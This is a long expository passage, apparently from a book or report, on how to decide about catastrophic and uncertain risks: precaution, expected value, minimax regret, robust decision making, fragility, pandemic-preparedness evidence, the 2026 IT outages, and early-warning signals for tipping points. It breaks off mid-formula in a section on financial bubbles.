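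Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable, because repeated exposure eventually makes ruin almost certain. This reasoning fails if the risk shrinks quickly enough. If the risk is 1 per cent a year for the first decade and halves each decade after that, the chance of never being ruined is about 82 per cent. It can therefore make sense to accept a temporary risk while working to reduce it, but not to accept the same risk every year indefinitely.

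Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm from ruin is infinite because it lasts for ever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. But if the harm is infinite, a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin is as bad as a 5 per cent chance, and the calculation gives no basis for choosing between them. Adding up the finite losses from ruin is more useful. If closing the port would also cost it $4,000 million in future earnings, the total loss is $5,000 million and the break-even probability falls from 1 to 0.2 per cent. Protection is then worth buying across most of the engineers' range.

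### The precautionary principle

Governments have adopted several versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

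Taleb and colleagues propose a version that is strict but covers fewer cases. It requires near-certainty that an action is safe, but only if the action could cause irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. They call for ordinary risk management when harm stays local, even if severe. The port's surge would do great damage in one place, so the principle does not apply to it.

Taleb and colleagues compare nuclear power with genetically modified crops. A reactor accident can do enormous damage, but scientists have studied its effects extensively, and small amounts of nuclear power do not threaten the whole planet. Modified crops can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control, and by 2014 they made up almost 90 per cent of American maize. Taleb and colleagues therefore want severe limits on the crops but accept cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power. They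 exempt vaccines, and antibiotics if their use stays limited.

This approach treats doubt as a reason for caution. Someone who distrusts climate models has to consider a wider range of outcomes, including worse ones. If the worst outcome is ruin, greater uncertainty usually increases the danger, and the possibility of better outcomes cannot make up for it.

Evidence may also arrive too late. Writing about COVID-19 in 2020, Taleb and colleagues argued that early action is much cheaper because a disease multiplies while people wait for better data. They compared the situation to that of a passenger who doubts the pilot and can leave the plane only before take-off. They also acknowledged that some risk claims are "frivolous" and again restricted precaution to systemic risks that multiply.

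The case against modified crops is less convincing than the case for acting early against a pandemic. Epidemics have killed millions of people, and how infections multiply is well understood. A modified gene can spread too, but that alone does not show that it could destroy the food supply, so the case against modified crops also depends on a judgement about how plausible that outcome is.

### Precaution has risks of its own

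Banning something can also be dangerous. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of these risks. For example, they notice losses more than missed benefits and often assume that nature is benign.

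Growing golden rice, which scientists modified to provide a source of vitamin A, could have unknown ecological effects, but banning it could leave more people with a vitamin deficiency. Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. They also say there are other ways to provide the vitamin, such as adding it to food, and they compare using modified crops to fight hunger with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty.

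Their reply works only when there is a safe alternative to the option that could lead to ruin. A new technology might endanger civilisation but also be the best defence against another danger, in which case both adopting and rejecting it could lead to ruin. Taleb and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that interventions against one systemic threat can create new ones, and they generally prefer removing the source of a threat to adding something new.

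A related rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, imagines a choice between two options. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, the second option seems clearly better.

Gardiner takes his conditions for using the maximin rule from the philosopher John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and find the worst outcome of the riskier option unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. The choice in his example is easy because it meets these conditions, but many real cases do not. Sunstein notes that avoiding the worst case may be very expensive, prevent large benefits or create other dangers of unknown probability. For the port, maximin would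 justify paying almost $1,000 million a year to avoid a loss of $1,000 million, even if the chance of a surge were one in a million.

### Two hundred threats

A government cannot prepare for every threat, and Tetlock and colleagues argue that it therefore needs probability judgements to choose among them. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

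Suppose there are 200 threats like the port's. Each would cause a loss of $1,000 million and costs $10 million a year to prevent, so protection against all of them costs $2,000 million a year. Suppose also that 20 of the threats have a yearly probability of 5 per cent and the other 180 have a yearly probability of 0.1 per cent.

| Choice | Yearly cost ($ million) | Expected loss averted ($ million) |
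|---|---|---|
| Protect against all 200 | 2,000 | 1,180 |
| Protect against 20 chosen at random | 200 | 118 |
| Protect against 20, half of them from the likelier group | 200 | 510 |
| Protect against the 20 likeliest | 200 | 1,000 |

Protecting against every threat costs more than it saves, and so does protecting against threats chosen at random. A government that correctly identifies only half of the likelier threats still averts losses worth more than twice what the protection costs. It can benefit without precise probabilities, but only if it is better than chance at identifying the likelier threats.

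Taleb and colleagues would shorten the list by asking whether each harm can spread through a whole system. People can often judge this from how the system is connected, without calculating a probability, and the test would remove most of the 200 threats. But deciding whether a threat could credibly lead to ruin still requires at least a rough judgement of probability. Tetlock's objection therefore applies even to the restricted principle, although it is much less damaging when only a few threats remain.

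### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Expected-value calculations can also give too much weight to implausible disasters. If someone claims that a disaster has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a loss of $1,000 trillion, the expected loss is $1,000. A listener who doubts the claim could divide the probability by a thousand, but the claimant could then multiply the loss by a million. If claimed losses can grow faster than their probabilities shrink, a planner who relies on expected value could spend the whole budget on the least credible threats. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

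The assumptions behind the dismal theorem make zero consumption infinitely bad. Nordhaus shows that society should then pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 10 to the power of −1,000,000. He proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as people place a finite value on reducing their own risk of death.

Limiting the size of the loss prevents infinite demands for protection, but a high limit can still produce very large ones. Another solution is to ignore threats whose probability is below some threshold, but many small risks can add up. If 10,000 independent threats each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 per cent. The threshold should therefore apply to the combined probability of a class of similar threats, not to each threat separately.

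It also helps to ask what evidence supports the probability. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, so a small chance of a collision can be a good reason to spend money. If the only evidence for a threat is the claim itself, paying might be as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, in which case the expected-value calculation gives no reason to pay.

### Minimax regret

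The port's engineers disagree about the probability, but their estimates are all credible. The port can apply minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, to this range of estimates without giving any of them more weight. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice for someone who knew the true probability. Under the rule, the port chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret across the range.

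| True yearly probability | Cost with protection ($ million) | Expected cost without it ($ million) | Regret from buying | Regret from not buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

The port's maximum regret is $9 million a year if it buys the protection and $40 million if it doesn't, so buying is the better choice under the rule. If the port could buy part of the protection at a proportional price, it could reduce its maximum regret further. Covering a fraction f of the loss gives a regret of $9f million at the lowest probability and $40(1 − f) million at the highest. The maximum regret is smallest when these are equal, which happens when f is about 82 per cent and the regret is $7.3 million.

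The answer depends only on the highest and lowest estimates. If the highest were below 1.9 per cent, the rule would favour not buying. One engineer with an extreme view can therefore determine the result, so the port should check what supports both estimates before using the rule.

The table shows the port's regret under different possible probabilities of a surge. If the port calculated regret for each outcome instead, its regret would be $990 million for not buying protection when a surge came, and $10 million for buying it when none did. The rule would then ignore probability almost as completely as maximin does, favouring protection at any price below $500 million a year, however unlikely the surge.

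Minimax regret does not set priorities among many threats either. If the estimates for each of the 200 threats had the same range as the port's, following the rule would mean buying protection against all of them.

### Robust decision making

Besides the probability, the port may be uncertain about whether the protection would hold and how large the surge would be. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for finding a plan that does acceptably across many possible futures instead of the best plan for one forecast.

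1. Agree on what counts as an acceptable result.
2. Choose a plan and simulate it under many combinations of assumptions.
3. Find the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.
5. Compare what the remaining plans cost and where they still fail.

Suppose that the port wants its expected yearly cost, including protection, to stay at or below $25 million. It considers probabilities from 0.1 to 5 per cent and allows for the protection to avert anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent of the loss. Without protection, the port misses its target whenever the probability is above 2.5 per cent. With protection, the expected cost is

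10 + 1,000 · p · (1 − e)

where p is the yearly probability and e the share of the loss averted. The port then misses its target only if the probability is above 3 per cent and the protection also works badly. At 5 per cent, for example, the protection must avert at least 70 per cent of the loss.

Settling the dispute between 0.1 and 2 per cent would not change whether the protected port meets its target, so the port should find out how well the protection works. It could buy the protection, test it every year, and add a backup if the tests go badly. If the backup costs $5 million a year and halves any remaining loss, the plan can meet the target at a 5 per cent probability even when the main protection prevents only 60 per cent of the loss.

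Lempert and his colleague David Groves used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in a fast-growing region east of Los Angeles. The agency already had a long-term plan but did not know how climate change would affect its supplies. The simulations showed that the plan could become very expensive if rainfall declined sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain replenished the region's groundwater.

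In results published in 2010, far fewer of the simulated futures led to very high costs when the agency could adjust its plan as conditions changed. The agency could do better still by expanding groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, monitoring supply and demand, and, if it foresaw shortages, investing in efficiency and storm-water capture.

The share of simulated futures in which a plan succeeds is not its probability of success, because a plan that does well in most simulations could still fail in the future that is most likely to happen. The simulations include only the uncertainties that someone thought of, so they cannot test a plan against a completely unforeseen event. The results do show that the agency could find a much better plan without agreeing on a climate forecast.

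### Choosing a rule

Which of these rules suits a decision depends mainly on whether the loss is recoverable, whether harm can spread, and whether the plan can change later.

| Situation | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| All credible probabilities lie on the same side of the break-even point | Expected value |
| The range includes the break-even point, but the loss is limited and recoverable | Minimax regret over the credible probabilities |
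| Several things are uncertain and people can adjust the plan later | Robust decision making |
| Many threats compete for one budget | Expected value with rough probabilities, checked for sensitivity |
| An action could plausibly cause irreversible harm that multiplies through a whole system, and a safer alternative exists | The precautionary principle |

The port should buy the protection if it could survive a surge and considers the engineers' range credible. The case for buying is stronger if a surge would close the port for good, because the loss would then include all its future earnings.

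Decisions are hardest when every option carries some risk of ruin. Precaution cannot settle them, and a rule based on the worst case treats all the options as equally bad. People then have to compare the chances of ruin, even if their estimates are poor, and prefer options that let them change course as they learn more.

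## Preparation that works without naming the threat

Unlike a port deciding whether to pay for storm protection, a hospital manager can check how well the hospital would cope with sudden demand without naming a threat. The manager compares the number of beds with different numbers of patients, and the result is the same whether the patients come from a heatwave, a train crash or an unknown virus.

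Suppose a hospital has 120 beds and every patient stays one day. If 100 patients arrive each day, everyone gets a bed. If arrivals alternate between 50 and 150, the average is still 100, but the hospital turns away 30 people every second day, or 15 a day on average, because it can't save empty beds from quiet days for busy ones.

A forecast of average demand would be correct in both cases. The difference comes from how fast the harm grows as demand swings further. With swings of 60 either side of 100, the hospital turns away 20 people a day instead of 15. A hospital with 150 beds would turn away nobody at swings of 50 and five people a day at swings of 60. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012) formally defines fragility as how much the expected losses beyond a chosen level grow when the spread of possible shocks increases. Managers can use such a measure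 to compare two hospitals, but not to predict the size of the next swing.

### Seven measures and their costs

The simplest way to make the hospital less fragile is to add spare capacity. Thirty more beds would cover swings of 50, but the hospital would have to pay for them on quiet days too. Taleb compares spare capacity to a financial option, which people pay for whether or not they use it. Spare capacity fails when the shock exceeds it, and it is hard to know how much is enough. On one day in August 2007, Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its average daily volume of transactions, and Taleb asks whether 29 times would have broken the system.

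Redundancy means having a second component that can do the same job, such as a backup generator. If each of two generators fails to start 1 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If both stand in a basement that floods one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, and a third generator in the same basement would reduce that chance by less than a tenth.

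Splitting a system into parts that fail independently stops one failure from spreading. If an electricity grid has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, engineers could split it into ten independent regions that each have the same 1 per cent chance. The expected loss stays the same and it becomes almost impossible for all ten regions to collapse together, but at least one region now fails in almost 10 per cent of years. Separate parts also cannot share spare capacity. If 150 patients arrive at one 120-bed hospital and 50 at another, the two can treat everyone by moving 30 patients. Connections like this may also spread failures, since transferred patients can carry an infection.

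Diversity protects against flaws that identical parts share. If half of a company's computers run one operating system and half run another, a fault in either system stops only half of them. But the company needs staff who understand both systems, and it is exposed to the faults of both. If the work requires both halves, diversity makes things worse, because a fault in either system stops all of it.

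Limits on debt and exposure leave room for mistakes, whatever their cause, but they reduce profits in good years. If assets worth $100 million earn 5 per cent and loans cost 4 per cent, owners who borrowed $50 million to buy the assets make 6 per cent on their own money, while those who borrowed $97 million make about 37 per cent. A limit also fails if a firm can take the same risk in a way the limit does not cover, such as guaranteeing someone else's loans.

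People can also make changes in small, reversible steps. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls that when he ran technology for the city of Chicago and later for a hedge fund, he let software fixes "bake in", waiting to see whether they broke anything for other users. Waiting delays the fix, and it doesn't help if the harm appears late. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that Microsoft traced a worldwide outage in November 2026 partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing that summer.

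The last measure is the ability to improvise, which matters most when nobody prepared for the shock. It requires people who understand the system, permission to depart from normal procedures, and equipment with more than one use. Organisations have to train people for it and accept some loss of control, since people who improvise can make mistakes. Improvisation fails when events move faster than people can work out what is happening.

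### Robust, resilient and antifragile

A system is robust if a shock hardly changes how well it performs, and resilient if its performance drops but recovers. The 150-bed hospital is robust to swings of 50. A 120-bed hospital that can open a temporary ward within two days is resilient, although it turns people away until the ward opens.

Taleb calls something antifragile if it gains from variation. Suppose an agency receives $1,000 for each patient it houses after the 120-bed hospital turns them away. The agency earns nothing when demand is steady at 100, but an average of $15,000 a day when demand alternates between 50 and 150.

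A simple test covers both the hospital and the agency. Let f(x) be the result when demand is x, and let d be the size of the swing. Then calculate

A = [f(x + d) + f(x − d)]/2 − f(x)

A negative value of A indicates fragility, zero indicates robustness and a positive value indicates antifragility. If each patient turned away counts as −1, A is −15 for the hospital and +$15,000 for the agency. The result depends on the size of the swing, d. When d is 20, the hospital never runs out of beds, so A is zero and the hospital looks robust.

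Resilience does not describe the agency, because the agency has no loss to recover from. Antifragility is therefore a useful additional concept when people choose investments or research projects in which they can lose only their stake but might gain far more. Taleb similarly contrasts a biotechnology company, whose surprises are usually good, with a bank, whose surprises are almost all bad.

People also call a system antifragile if it learns from a shock and becomes stronger. The term adds little in this sense, since many definitions of resilience already include learning. Antifragility is also a poor goal for protection against catastrophe. The agency gains only because the hospital's patients lose out, and it would gain nothing from an earthquake that destroyed its own building. A society facing ruin has no one else whose losses it could gain from, so it needs robustness and resilience.

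### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The hospital example does not show whether real organisations that score well on preparation cope better with real shocks. COVID-19 accidentally provided the largest test of this. In October 2019, months before the disease spread around the world, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to infectious disease outbreaks in general. *Health system resilience and pandemic response* reports that the United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while Singapore ranked 24th and China 51st.

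Early results seemed to discredit the index. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher scores had somewhat more recorded deaths per million people. The correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After they adjusted for other factors, the score did not predict deaths and was of little use for predicting how soon a country found its first case. Age mattered much more, with each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher.

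The timing of the comparison also mattered. *The Global Health Security Index: Another Look* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that, across major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between scores and death rates was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

Another distortion is that well-prepared countries record a larger share of their deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case. A preparedness score 10 per cent higher was associated with a recorded death rate 3 per cent higher. The death rate was 7 per cent lower after correcting for missed deaths, and 10 per cent lower after also correcting for age. Only the last result was close to statistically significant.

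Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) rather than recorded COVID-19 deaths for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. To correct for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The correlation between Index scores and excess death rates was +0.11 before this correction and −0.39 after it. The corrected figure means that scores account for about 15 per cent of the variation between countries. The correlation remained when they allowed for national income.

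That result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and the link disappeared when they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped to write the index, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation.

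Other studies confirm it only in part. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, adjusted for age, income and other conditions in 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index: Useful for guiding pandemic preparedness*, analysed islands separately and found that higher scores predicted fewer excess deaths elsewhere, after adjusting for income and corruption. In a non-island place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer. Scores did not predict excess deaths on islands.

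Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 59 countries from 2020 to 2024 in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. Countries with higher index scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in the first two years, but the relationship mostly disappeared when they analysed rich countries and emerging economies separately. They conclude that the index mainly reflects wealth and institutions. However, splitting 59 countries leaves small groups, so they could have missed a modest effect.

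Preparation appeared to go with more deaths mostly because the comparisons were poor. The evidence that it saved lives is weaker than its supporters suggest, because the result depends on how researchers estimate deaths and adjust for wealth. The quality of government seems to matter more than the overall preparedness score. Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with more effective governments tended to have fewer age-adjusted excess deaths (a correlation of −0.60). Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections where people trusted one another and their government. They calculate that if trust caused the difference, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have prevented 40 per cent of infections.

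The United States shows that having resources does not guarantee using them. It ranks first in the index, but Ledesma and colleagues rank it only 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted excess deaths. They attribute this partly to differing state strategies, mixed messages to the public, and early rules that slowed the rollout of diagnostic equipment. Those rules kept people who had the means to improvise from doing so. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle* argues instead that economic inequality, not preparedness scores, predicts pandemic outcomes.

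### Childhood vaccination during the pandemic

Preparation may be easier to judge by whether ordinary services keep running. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, followed coverage of 12 childhood vaccines in 191 countries. They compared changes in coverage between countries that scored at least 57 on the GHS Index and the rest, after removing the index's question about vaccination.

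| Index score | Countries | Average coverage, 2015–2019 | Average coverage, 2020–2022 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 or more | 22 | 92.9% | 92.5% | −0.4 |
| Below 57 | 169 | 86.3% | 83.0% | −3.3 |

Vaccine coverage fell by 2.9 percentage points less in the better-prepared group. After adjusting for income and region, Headley and colleagues estimated the benefit at 0.91 points a year, with a 95 per cent range of 0.41 to 1.41. In a country with a million infants, that is about 9,100 more children receiving a typical vaccine each year.

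Comparing changes instead of levels removes any lasting difference between the groups, which makes this stronger evidence than a simple correlation. But Headley and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0 to 100 and chose 57 because it was the lowest that showed a significant benefit, which weakens the evidence by making a chance result more likely. Of the 22 countries above the cut-off, 19 were high-income and none was poor, so the adjustment for income had few similar countries to compare.

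### The outages of November 2026

Organisations can share a weakness because they respond to the same danger in the same way. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, among others. A network fault at the aviation agency stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. Goldstein lists a disaster-recovery test among the causes, so preparation itself seems to have started one of the outages.

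In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites. NSA (2026) recommended critical patches to fix them, and attackers were exploiting the flaws within days. The NSA's own classified network failed on 17 November. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of disruption and quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who said that patching had left some systems unable to restart as expected. Staff then had to arrive at staggered times because logging in put the most strain on the recovering network (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*).

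Clayton's explanation covers only the NSA, so hurried patching does not explain the whole cluster. But it does show how a shared response can make organisations with separate networks fail together. Suppose that each of 100 organisations has a 5 per cent chance that a patch will disable it for three days. If they install the patch at different times over 150 days, about five fail, and on most days none is down. If they all install it on the same day, about five are down together, and none can learn from another's failure before installing it. If they stagger the installation, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the first 20 organisations fails and can warn the other 80.

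Delay leaves a known flaw open to attackers, and Goldstein argues that waiting for others to test a patch first is now too risky. Microsoft alone fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in one month. An organisation can reduce the conflict between patching quickly and testing first by patching its internet-facing machines immediately and keeping an older, disconnected copy of its essential services until the patch has proved safe. This combines redundancy, separation and diversity, but it requires paying for a second system.

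### Plans for named threats

A plan for a particular threat usually works better than general preparation if that threat arrives. Suppose a city can afford either a barrier that prevents 90 per cent of flood losses or a larger emergency service that prevents 20 per cent of losses from any disaster. The barrier is the better choice if floods cause more than 20/90, or about 22 per cent, of all expected losses. Because the city has records of floods but none of disasters that nobody has thought of, it will tend to overestimate the share due to floods. This is a reason to favour the emergency service when the comparison is close.

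The pandemic offers some support for measures aimed at a specific threat. Boyd and colleagues report an average of 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 193 elsewhere. Many islands had closed or tightly controlled their borders, which works against an infectious disease that has not yet arrived but not against an earthquake. Islands also had a geographic advantage that other countries could not easily copy.

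Preparing for a known threat can also help with unforeseen ones. A laboratory built to detect influenza can often test for other viruses, whereas a flood barrier has only one use. If two plans for a known threat cost about the same, the one that provides staff and equipment with other uses is worth more.

### Slack and risk-taking

Whether spare capacity is wasteful, as its critics claim, depends on how much demand varies. Suppose a hospital bed costs $200,000 a year, so that 30 extra beds cost $6 million. If demand alternates between 50 and 150, the extra beds serve about 5,500 people a year who would otherwise have gone without, at roughly $1,100 each. If demand is always 100, they serve nobody. Average demand is the same in both cases, so an accountant who looks only at the average will miss the difference.

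Competition makes even worthwhile slack hard to keep. Taleb argues that financial markets push companies towards efficiency because managers want to meet analysts' earnings targets. Goldstein cites a 2026 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 62 per cent of American technology leaders said that pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security. The critics are still right that slack needs a limit. A hospital with 1,000 beds for 100 patients would take money from other care, and managers can excuse almost any surplus as resilience.

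A more serious objection is that people take greater risks when they feel protected. Suppose a dyke reduces the yearly chance of a flood from 1 to 0.2 per cent, and people respond by building until the property behind it is worth $5 billion instead of $1 billion. If every flood destroys all of that property, the expected loss is $10 million a year both before and after, but the dyke has replaced more frequent disasters with rarer ones that are five times as large.

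Taleb sees the same pattern in finance. He writes that banks' exposure to rare events grew enormously after the Federal Reserve helped rescue Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. He also complains that bankers kept the bonuses they earned from hidden risks after those risks ruined their firms.

The effect should be strongest where the people who choose the risk keep the gains and others bear the losses. Few people would take more risks with their health because a hospital added 30 beds, but a developer can sell the houses behind a dyke and leave before the flood. A city that builds a dyke therefore needs to restrict building behind it, and a government that protects banks needs to limit their debts and recover bonuses when their bets fail.

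## Warning signs and responses agreed in advance

A good warning lets people pay for protection only while the danger is higher than usual. Spare hospital beds, for example, cost money even when nobody needs them. A manager who knew a month ahead that demand would surge could open a temporary ward and close it when demand fell.

A warning prevents harm only if four parts work: an indicator, a threshold, a decision and an action. Before a flood, a gauge measures the river upstream, planners have set the level that counts as dangerous, an official orders an evacuation, and residents leave. But the gauge may be on the wrong tributary, or the planners may have set the level so low that the alarm sounds every spring. The official may wait for certainty, and the residents may have nowhere to go. If each part works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four work together about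 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Installing a gauge that works 99 per cent of the time raises this only to 51 per cent.

Most research on early warning is about the indicator, and much of it looks for signals that would work in many different systems.

### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

At a tipping point, a small change abruptly moves a system into a different state. A clear lake can take in fertiliser from nearby farms for years with little visible change, then turn murky, and it may stay murky even if the farmers cut back.

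Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain why such a system may give notice while its average condition hardly changes. In their simplest model, the state of the system, x, changes at the rate

dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b)

Here a is the normal state, b is a higher value beyond which x does not return to a, and c is a positive constant. A small shock ε moves the system to a + ε, where the rate of change is approximately −c(b − a)ε. The disturbance therefore shrinks as e^(−kt), where k = c(b − a) is the recovery rate. As conditions worsen, b moves closer to a and k falls towards zero, an effect called critical slowing down. When the distance has halved, the system takes twice as long to recover from the same small shock.

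Ecologists can rarely disturb a whole lake to time its recovery, but weather and other small shocks disturb it constantly. If y is the deviation from the normal state, measured at regular intervals, then

next y = r · y + new shock, where r = e^(−k)

The number r is the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each observation resembles the one before. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the variance of y is 1/(1 − r²). The autocorrelation and the variance both rise as recovery slows.

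| Recovery rate k | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 50.5 |

Some systems also "flicker" between two states before they settle into the new one. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes lake sediments in which nutrient indicators swung between clear and murky conditions for years before the lake turned murky permanently.

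The best evidence for the theory comes from an experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete.

### False signals and missing ones

Outside experiments, the signals have done much worse. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) measured the signals' error rates on three records: a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory, and an ice core covering the start of a glacial period. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, and simulated 500 new records from each model. They then tested how well rising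 variance could tell the two kinds of record apart, and tried a more demanding method that compares how well the two models fit.

| Record | Transitions caught by rising variance, at 5% false alarms | Transitions caught by comparing models, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from rising variance, when catching 90% | False alarms from comparing models, when catching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
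| Water fleas | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Rising variance was hardly better than guessing on two of the three records, even though the simulated transitions were of the kind the theory describes.

A system can also collapse by chance, without being pushed towards a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size, and kept conditions constant. The population still collapsed in 266 runs. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common before those collapses than in the simulations as a whole. To collapse by chance, a population has to drift unusually far in one direction, and in the data such a drift resembles slow recovery. Yet at the time of the apparent warning, the population was still likely to recover.

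In a Californian trial, the prosecution argued that fewer than one person in 12 million would match the description of the culprit. A large population may contain several people who match, so this figure is not the probability that a matching person is innocent. Researchers make a similar mistake when they collect famous collapses, find a signal before most of them and conclude that the signal predicts collapse. They also need to count how often the signal appears without a collapse following.

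*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested such signals on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to an abrupt change and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance, even though the researchers had prepared the data in whatever way gave the most correct predictions for the changing lakes. This was partly because few of the abrupt changes were true tipping points. The researchers found only four among the nine lakes' animal and plant plankton.

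In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested the method on ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes. The researchers scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. Average temperature, which can be used without any theory of tipping points, scored highest at 0.66, but with so few colonies that could easily be luck. At the threshold that best balanced false alarms against missed collapses, the average-temperature alarm eventually sounded for all ten hives, including the five that survived.

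In their simulations, the signals became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days of data. A mite infestation can destroy a colony within one or two years, which may partly explain the failure.

The absence of a signal doesn't show that a system is safe either. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in a system with many variables, the slowing may occur in a combination of them that nobody is measuring. Critical slowing down is therefore useful as a warning mainly where people already know that a system has a tipping point and can measure the right quantity often.

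### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette looks for a different kind of signal. He argues that some of the largest events, which he calls dragon kings, do not fit the power law that describes the sizes of smaller events. If sizes follow a power law all the way up, a great earthquake is just a small one that did not stop growing, and nothing distinguishes it at the start. According to *Prediction* (2010), the name combines a dragon, an animal outside the normal kingdom, with a king, whose fortune can exceed anything his subjects' wealth would suggest.

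Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, reports extreme outliers, which he calls dragon-kings, in six kinds of data, including city sizes, falls in financial markets and epileptic seizures. He attributes them to mechanisms that do not operate in smaller events and that often appear near a tipping point. If he is right, a curve fitted to smaller events will underestimate the largest ones, but people who monitor the mechanism may be able to anticipate them. However, a record rarely contains more than a few such outliers, and Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, call the field "very delicate and difficult" partly because data are scarce.

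Financial bubbles are the main test. In Sornette's account, investors copy one another, so rising prices attract buyers who push prices up faster. The growth rate itself then increases, which cannot continue. His group fits the price P at time t with the log-periodic power law:

ln P = A + B(t_c − t)^β + C(t_c − t)^β · cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)

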